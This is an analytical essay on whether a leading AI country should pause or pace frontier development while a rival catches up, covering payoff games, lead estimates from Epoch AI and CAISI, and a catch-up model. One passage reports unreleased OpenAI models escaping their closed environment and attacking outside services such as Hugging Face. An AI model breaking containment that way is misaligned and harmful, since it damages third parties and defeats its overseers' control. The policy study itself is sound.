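# Pausing AI development while a rival catches up: the strategic case and the objections

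## What is being proposed when someone calls for a pause in an AI race?

A pause in AI development would stop work on making the most capable AI systems more capable, while people keep using existing systems and researchers keep working on safety. Most people who propose a pause think companies and countries are building AI faster than anyone is learning to control it. They almost always face the objection that a country that stops will lose its place to one that doesn't. The debate is usually about the United States, whose companies have the most capable systems, and China, whose companies are some months behind, but the arguments apply to any leader and follower.

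One reply to the objection that a rival would catch up is that the leader can pause without falling behind if it resumes by about the time the follower draws level. Another is that both sides could stop together under an agreement. These proposals have different weaknesses, and someone who calls for a pause may mean either of them or something else.

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, more than 31,000 by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The labs did not pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder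 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME on 29 March that he had refused to sign because, unlike most critics, he thought the letter asked for too little. By 2026 a milder proposal had become popular, called pacing, which meant slowing down without stopping. In July of that year more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, and the think tank IFP examined their request in a report the next month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach safety researchers much, and he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly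 reduce the risk.

### Why a few months could matter

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that companies have not yet released. A rule that covered only public products would let a company keep improving its models in private. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. A company splits its compute between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer, and a chip used for one of these can't be used for another at the same time.

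Compute is therefore the natural thing for a pause to restrict. In the simplest version, set out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, the government requires companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. This leaves none for training, but also none for safety research. The group would like to leave room for safety research but expects trouble, since most research mixes safety and capability work and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. For longer-lasting rules, it suggests making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, so that a company that used that compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

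The urgency comes from AI companies' increasing use of AI to do AI research. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate all of this research by 2028, and that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling roughly every seven months. In August 2026, it was less clear whether using AI for research was speeding up progress overall. Anthropic's measurements put its newest models on a steeper trend, while those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. A month later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

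If that process goes far enough, the result is a takeoff, a period in which AI does much of AI research and progress speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a takeoff that at full speed lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of that distance and about 3 to cover the second. A rival that follows the same course six months later trails by about a tenth of the whole distance when the leader is six months in, and by about seven tenths when the leader finishes, though the delay is still six months. These numbers are hypothetical, but any strong acceleration would produce the same pattern.

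Many of these writers also expect the most danger during a takeoff. In this debate, a catastrophe means loss of control over AI, or another AI disaster, that destroys what both sides value, whereas losing the race is bad for only one side. The warning Amodei takes most seriously came in July 2026, when a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears a more capable group of agents with the same faults.

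### What it means to be six months ahead

Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 points on a test and the follower's best system scores 70. The capability gap, the difference in ability between the two, is 30 points. If the leader has been gaining 5 points a month, it scored 70 six months ago. Its raw lead, the time since it was where the follower is now, is therefore six months.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. It depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Gan divides that progress into the follower's own research and diffusion, which is the progress it makes by learning from, copying or stealing the leader's work. Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and also gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. When the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy, and the follower gradually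 uses up what there is. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it brings only 2 points a month when the gap is down to 15 points, and almost nothing near the end. With these numbers, the follower makes up the first 15 points in just under four months and needs more than eight for the rest, so a six-month raw lead becomes a catch-up time of about twelve months.

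The example is close to what people believe about the real case. The AI Futures Project puts the American raw lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That estimate is a judgement, and Gan chose the model's parameters to match it, so the model shows how the estimate could be right but isn't evidence that it is. Catching up can also take less time than the raw lead. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months.

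### Four proposals with one name

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* reports on a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by "pause". People use the word for at least four different proposals.

In a unilateral pause, one side stops regardless of what the other does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls the purest case "dropping out of the race" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In this case, a country or company stops even though it will fall behind. It might do so because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, even if someone else then does, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on everyone else. It can still do safety research and share the results, but whoever stays in the race continues to create the risk.

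A pause limited to the length of the lead is also unilateral, but only a leader can do it, and the leader resumes development before the follower overtakes it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The AI Futures Project describes it as breathing room and says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. How long such a pause can last depends on how quickly the rival catches up.

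In a coordinated pause, two or more sides stop development, each on condition that the others do too. This is what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted from the labs. As long as everyone complies, the capability gap stays the same, and the follower's lag no longer limits how long the pause can last. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, and that international agreements could provide years and potentially decades. But a coordinated pause requires each side to be able to check on the other. The worry is a breakout, in which one side secretly resumes development during the pause. The other side then has a limited time, called its response window, to detect the breakout and restart before it loses its position.

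Some proposals go further and call for a halt with no end date. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can go on without catastrophic risk, which the team thinks might take decades. A Future of Life Institute statement of September 2025 similarly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Neither proposal makes the end of the halt depend on a rival's position. MIRI's team also wants an "Off Switch", the legal and technical machinery that would let governments halt AI if they chose to. One can favour building that machinery without favouring a halt. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay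 from 2023, warns of a considerable chance that society would impose an open-ended ban in practice, even if advocates intended only a brief pause.

Pacing, which means slowing down without stopping, is the milder form of each of these. One country can do it alone. The AI Futures Project suggests, for instance, that American companies might be required to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. A leading country can slow down enough to gain time while still staying ahead. Two countries can pace together by raising a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, as the United States and China do for a while in the scenario *AI 2040*, which Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises. A milder alternative to an open-ended halt is a standing rule that nobody moves to the next level of capability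 without meeting the safety standard for it. Carlsmith prefers something like this to a single pause after which the old race resumes.

Someone who supports "pacing" has not necessarily agreed to pause anything, though. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. IFP finds the term vague and points out that a "paced" version of automated AI research could still improve AI much faster than companies improve it today.

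### The argument for spending the lead

The case for a pause limited to the length of the lead is short:

1. The leader has spare time, because the follower would need months to draw level even if the leader stood still.
2. The leader can use the spare time for safety work, which makes catastrophe less likely once development resumes.
3. The follower cannot pass during the pause, because the leader restarts before the catch-up time runs out.
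4. The pause therefore lowers the risk and costs the leader little.

A pause allows time for safety work, and Carlsmith observes that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work. In Gan's model, what researchers learn during a pause protects every later, stronger system. A pause also removes the danger of training new systems with unknown properties, but not the danger of running existing ones. The claim that a pause "costs little" refers only to the race. It doesn't count the delay in getting the benefits of better AI, which IFP says include faster economic growth and new cures.

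A coordinated pause depends less on this argument. Neither side needs time to spare, because neither is advancing. The pause relies on an agreement rather than a lead, so it has other requirements.

The case for a pause rests on several premises, almost all of them disputed. Each side must do better when both hold back than when both race, which depends on how much it values winning compared with surviving. The leader must be able to estimate how long the rival will take to catch up, and to notice if that time is getting shorter. It must also be tolerable for the rival to draw level. Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch deny this in *AI Race*, arguing that even a brief Chinese advantage could tempt China's leaders to act against Taiwan. The length of the rival's lag must bear some relation to the time that safety work needs. If the pause is coordinated, each side must be able to detect a breakout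 in time to respond, and be willing to do so. A contest between two unified players must be a fair picture of a world with many competing companies. A halt in one country must stop the work, even when the companies have staff and data centres in several. The governments and companies that would do the pausing must also want to pause.

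## When does a state do better by pausing than by racing?

The usual objection to a pause implies that a country should race whatever its rival does, to gain a lead if the rival pauses and to keep up if it doesn't. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took roughly this view in 2024 when he called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and argues against his view. Which of them is right depends mostly on how dangerous racing is.

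### Three games from one table

Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 5 points. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race, either might win, and each gets 5 on average. The scores for racing apply only if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, both countries get 0. Let q' be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when one country races, and p' the chance when both do. It makes sense for p' to be lower than q', because either programme could go wrong and both are more rushed.

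A payoff table shows what a country can expect from each choice, given what its rival does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | 1 × q' |
| Race | 10 × q' | 5 × p' |

The rival faces the same table. A choice is a dominant strategy if it is the best one in both columns. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. Putting three sets of numbers into the table produces three different games:

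| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q' = 0.8, p' = 0.6 | pause 5, race 8 | pause 0.8, race 3 | Race whatever the rival does |
| q' = 0.4, p' = 0.3 | pause 5, race 4 | pause 0.4, race 1.5 | Do what the rival does |
| q' = 0.4, p' = 0.05 | pause 5, race 4 | pause 0.4, race 0.25 | Pause whatever the rival does |

With the safest numbers, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have got 5 if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

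When q' falls to 0.4 and p' to 0.3, racing alone is no longer worth the risk, but a country whose rival races still does better to race too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. It has two equilibria, one in which both countries pause and one in which both race. Both countries prefer the first, but each may still race if it doubts that the other will pause. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than about 52% likely to pause.

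If p' then drops to 0.05, so that disaster is almost certain when both countries race, pausing becomes the dominant strategy. A country would pause even if its rival kept racing, although the best it could then hope for is to lose the race.

The game the countries are in depends on two comparisons. Racing is better than pausing against a pausing rival if q' is above 0.5, and against a racing rival if p' is more than a fifth of q'. In a fourth combination (q' = 0.8 and p' = 0.1, for instance), each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never stop.

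The progression is similar in more elaborate models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms always race when the risk is low, may either race or pace when it is moderate, and always pace when it is high. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

### How dangerous does racing have to be?

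The threshold for q' is 0.5 because, in the example, catastrophe is 5 points worse than a mutual pause and winning is 5 points better. A country should therefore race alone only if it is more likely than not to survive. In general, if winning is better than a mutual pause by an amount W and catastrophe is worse by an amount D, racing alone is worse than a mutual pause when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D). According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should want a mutual pause at a 10% risk. If catastrophe is ninety-nine times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

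The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That holds only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post calls it conservative to assume that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, since catastrophe probably means extinction. But a commenter pointed out that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may also see winning as a matter of life and death.

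This formula omits the value of losing because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause is comparing the pause with racing alone, and it doesn't lose to its rival in either case. Fear of losing matters only if the rival might race. If losing were worth 4 points in the example instead of 1, the game would no longer be a stag hunt, because a country would do better by pausing even if its rival raced, getting 1.6 points instead of 1.5.

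The example favors pausing in two ways. It treats a mutual pause as completely safe, whereas under most proposals development would resume. If development after the pause still carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, the pause would be worth 4 points instead of 5, and racing alone would be the better choice whenever q' was above 0.4. A government therefore has to believe that the pause would make AI safer, not only that AI is dangerous. The example also leaves out AI's potential benefits to both countries. If these raised the value of a safe race to 9 points each, with q' at 0.8 and p' at 0.6, both countries would expect 5.4 points from racing together. That is more than they would get by pausing, so they would both prefer to race and would face no dilemma.

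The argument for a stag hunt can also be made without relying on the risk of catastrophe. Babic and Wong (2026) point out in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the sides in a race compete for something only one of them can have, while any number of people can use the same AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone run its models. Babic and Wong think the "stag" is partly the gains from commercial development and partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. This is a good argument for trade and talks. It is a weaker one for a pause, which they don't propose, because the prize Aschenbrenner has in mind is military superiority, and two countries cannot both have that.

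### Models that favour racing

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

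A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and in a coordination game, of which the stag hunt is one kind, if the loss is larger. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first a quarter of the time. The gain is then 2, so if c is above 2 and both countries are holding back, neither does better by accelerating. Despite the paper's title, then, the countries in the paper's model face a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small enough, and the paper doesn't estimate whether it is.

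Holding back is never dominant in this model, because once the rival accelerates, both countries face the full danger and holding back does nothing to reduce it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. Their baseline is also closer to pacing than to a pause, since one of the two countries is certain to build AGI in any case.

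In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose between pausing and racing in each round, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away, because a country that cheats faces a long period of retaliation. If AGI might arrive in the next round, a cheater could win before its rival had time to respond. On this account, countries will find restraint harder when they expect AGI soon, which is when many people think restraint matters most.

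Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also describe a prisoner's dilemma, but theirs does not depend on the size of the danger. They define a country's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is a positive number measuring how much the rival's strength hurts. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country does as little of it as it can. But that conclusion follows directly from the definition. If capability is the only thing that counts, no danger could ever be great enough to make a country stop. The economists' reason for leaving danger out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat while loss of control lies in the future. That may describe how governments think, but it doesn't show that they would be right to think so.

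By this formula alone, the countries may not have a dilemma. Suppose ψ is 0.5 and racing adds 10 to each country's capability. Each country's security then rises by 5, so both are better off if they race. Racing harms them only through the danger that the formula omits, which Catalini and colleagues include when they calculate how much safety would be best for the world.

Countries might also race after taking the danger fully into account. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which each country expects to lose by deploying AGI but deploys it anyway, because it expects to lose more by coming second. A catastrophe harms both countries whoever causes it, so fear of catastrophe gives neither a reason to let the other go first. This reasoning is sound for a country that is sure its rival will race, and in the worked example it explains how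 two countries in a stag hunt can end up in the worse equilibrium. The paper's pessimism about voluntary pause agreements is harder to accept for a stag hunt, because a country that trusts its rival to stop is choosing between racing, which carries some danger, and pausing, which carries none.

### When one side is ahead

The games so far treat the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one country to lead. Most of the team are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two of them also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Their model has four variables. The capability gap, which includes compute and GDP, determines which country is more likely to win. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from uncontrolled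 superintelligence, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, so C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a country gains from leading or speeding up.

A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the team bases on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses and wins has none. Their formulas give these results for two equally capable countries:

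| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing attractive at a lower C. Uncertainty especially strengthens the case for pausing alone, because cutting corners then does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

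The country that is ahead becomes willing to pause at a lower C than its rival does. In one example, the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1. Once C exceeds about 1, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, since it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from haste. The follower should keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.7, because hurrying is its main hope of winning. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome the team calls "Subversion". Above 3.7, both pause.

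The model of Roussel and colleagues is better evidence for pacing by a leader than for the moratorium they discuss, because a country that "pauses" in the model can still win. It takes every precaution and so moves more slowly, but in the example just given, the leader wins about two times in three even if it pauses while the follower races. The chance of winning is the whole reason for pausing against a racing rival, because nothing goes wrong if the careful country wins. A country that had really stopped would have no such chance until it resumed. It could then justify stopping while its rival raced only if two racing countries were much more dangerous than one, as they are in the worked example when p' is 0.05.

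*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that followers take more risks. Players who fell behind in a simulated race made more unsafe choices. But the races were short, the analysis was unplanned, and the risks fell on the players who took them, not on everyone. A follower may also be cautious while it is far behind. In the model of races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. A pause long enough for such a follower to catch up could remove its reason for caution.

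### When neither side knows who is ahead

Governments often have to choose between pausing and racing without knowing how capable their rivals are. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to look into nuclear weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him and studies how such uncertainty affects risk.

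In one model, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and neither has the option of stopping. Each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The result depends on how hostile they are to each other and on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. Suppose the states can see each other's capability and the better performer always wins. The leader then gives up as much performance as it can while staying level with the follower, so there is no safety when the two are equally capable. If hostility is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety and a lead of 0.45 allows half.

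Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap can relax, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Openness and secrecy are both at least as risky as when states don't know even their own capability and so can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

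The paper illustrates this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the contest. American officials could not see the real number and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviet Union was close to the United States or ahead of it, and the American satellite programme sped up at once. The paper has only four main cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with secrecy or openness, so they illustrate the model without really testing it.

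The model implies that if a leader considering a pause publishes evidence of a long lead, both sides should become calmer, while evidence of a short lead could have the opposite effect. However, the model tilts towards risk-taking because it gives catastrophe the same value as losing to the bitterest possible enemy. A state that thought catastrophe much worse than that would be more careful.

### When two governments disagree about the danger

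Governments act on their beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs may differ. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues assume it is known how bad losing control would be, though both teams name differing beliefs as a topic for later work. The worked example can show what happens when the two governments disagree about the danger.

One sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose a worried government believes that q' is 0.4 and p' is 0.3, which makes the game a stag hunt, while a sceptical one believes they are 0.8 and 0.6, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. The sceptical government races whatever the other does. The worried government knows this and races too, because it expects to get 1.5 by racing and 0.4 by pausing.

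The sceptic would still rather have a mutual pause, which it values at 5, than a mutual race, which it values at 3, so the two governments could still make an agreement. The worried government only needs assurance that the other side has stopped. The sceptic would also have to face a penalty for cheating that is larger than the 3 points it expects to gain by racing while the other side pauses.

If the worried government were even more afraid and put p' at 0.05, it would pause alone. The sceptic would keep racing because it would expect to get 8 points.

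Two worried governments can also end up racing if each takes the other for a sceptic. They face the smallest obstacle to pausing, since each would pause if it knew the other was worried too. But a public statement of concern may not convince a rival, because a sceptic would have good reason to make the same statement if it wanted its rival to pause while it kept racing.

What the governments concerned believe is uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that concern is growing among experts, the public and policymakers, but concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing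 outweigh the drawbacks.

A government's beliefs about its rival's intentions also matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, whether the United States should race depends on what it would gain by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma it should race anyway, but in a stag hunt it would do better to pause for as long as China also holds back.

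## How long can the leader stop before the rival draws level?

A leader that wants to stay ahead can stop for no longer than its catch-up time, which is how long the rival would take to draw level. Nobody can observe catch-up time while the leader is still advancing, so an estimate has to start from the measurable raw lead and then allow for how the rival's progress would change once the leader stopped. The second step is much less certain.

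### How far behind China is

The longest-running measurement comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

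The scores are not very precise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, runs from about 141 to 147 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, so that interval covers about five months of progress.

Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the comparison is also a rough guide to the Chinese lag. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so if the frontier gained them in four, it was moving at about 24 points a year. When the frontier moves faster, a follower can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

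The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, and in the spring it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 was about level with an Anthropic model four months older.

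Developers tend to report smaller gaps. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, all three scored between 90% and 96%, too close to the maximum to show much of a gap. Companies can also tune their models to public tests, and models may have seen the questions in training.

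The smallest published gaps between American and Chinese models need careful reading because they measure differences in score, not time. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7% between the top models from each country. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes growing doubts about whether benchmarks are reliable.

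Estimates diverged most in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead people had put at six to 12 months might have collapsed. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six, and added that each month now brings more progress than it used to.

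Tests of cyber skills supported the longer estimates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing centres, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, the best models ran code of their own choosing on the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. The gap may be narrowing, though. The British centre had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

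Most of these comparisons use release dates, but a pause would apply to unreleased models too. In a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one side pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The other replied that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, so the true gap was about six months. Release dates may soon be a poor guide to Chinese progress as well, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models proprietary.

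Anthropic said only that American systems were "at least several months" ahead in May. It thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible by 2028 if the United States tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Those policies would also help Anthropic against its competitors. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months still looks reasonable for the raw lead in general ability. An estimate of a few weeks depends on counting only released models or on using tests that the developers chose.

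### Why the lead in compute looks so much larger

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in capability. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one and estimated that this amounted to a lead of one to two years. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

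These figures measure different things. The first two estimate the chips each country has, while the Huawei figure covers one year's output and leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad. Policy could also change the ratio quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports IFP projections in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, ten times as much if smuggling continues, and about twice as much if Washington allows Nvidia to sell China its better chips.

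The AI Futures Project gave two reasons why America's much larger supply of compute had given it a lead of only a few months. First, America's compute was divided among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total and OpenAI had 5 to 10%, while China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China put most of its chips into one national project, that project would have about 10% of the world's compute, not far below the 15 to 20% that the group expected the leading American company to have. Second, the group wrote that "everyone is constantly stealing everyone else's algorithmic advances," so techniques leak in both directions.

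A follower might therefore be six months behind because it does nearly as much research as the leader, or because it does little research but copies well. The two look the same on Epoch's chart, but they would behave very differently if the leader stopped.

### Gan's model of catching up

Gan's model separates the two cases. It measures capability from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Progress depends on research compute and on how much current AI models help with the research. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. By the end of the takeoff, help from AI models makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, assuming the leader puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety.

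Gan estimated almost none of these figures from data. The 18-month takeoff, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan assumed the growth of compute and the returns on it.

The catch-up result needs only a simplified version in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G. Each month, the follower closes a fixed amount, a, by its own research, and a share, d, of whatever gap remains by diffusion. The gap after t months is then

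(G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

It reaches zero when e^(dt) equals 1 + dG/a. Gan writes u for dG/a, which is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from own research at the moment of the halt. Taking natural logarithms gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were advancing by a + dG a month. The leader was therefore at the follower's present level G / (a + dG) months ago, which is the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression that contains only u:

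catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

In the earlier example, a follower 30 points behind gained 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from diffusion, so a is 1, d is 4/30 and u is 4. The formula turns that six-month lead into a catch-up time of just over 12 months. With other values of u, a six-month lead gives these results:

| u | Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time |
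|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 8.3 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 12.0 months |
| 9 | 90% | 15.4 months |

The follower that depends most on copying takes longest to catch up, because it loses most when the leader stops producing things to copy. The table keeps the lead at six months, so a follower that copies less must be doing more research of its own. Copying still helps a follower catch up. Gan calculates that halving the rate of diffusion, with nothing else changed, would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

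### Is 12 months too long?

In Gan's full model, a six-month lag produces a catch-up time of 12 months only if diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Some evidence supports a large share. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models, and Anthropic says much the same about distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Both want a crackdown on the practice, though, and "much" could mean 40% as easily as 80%.

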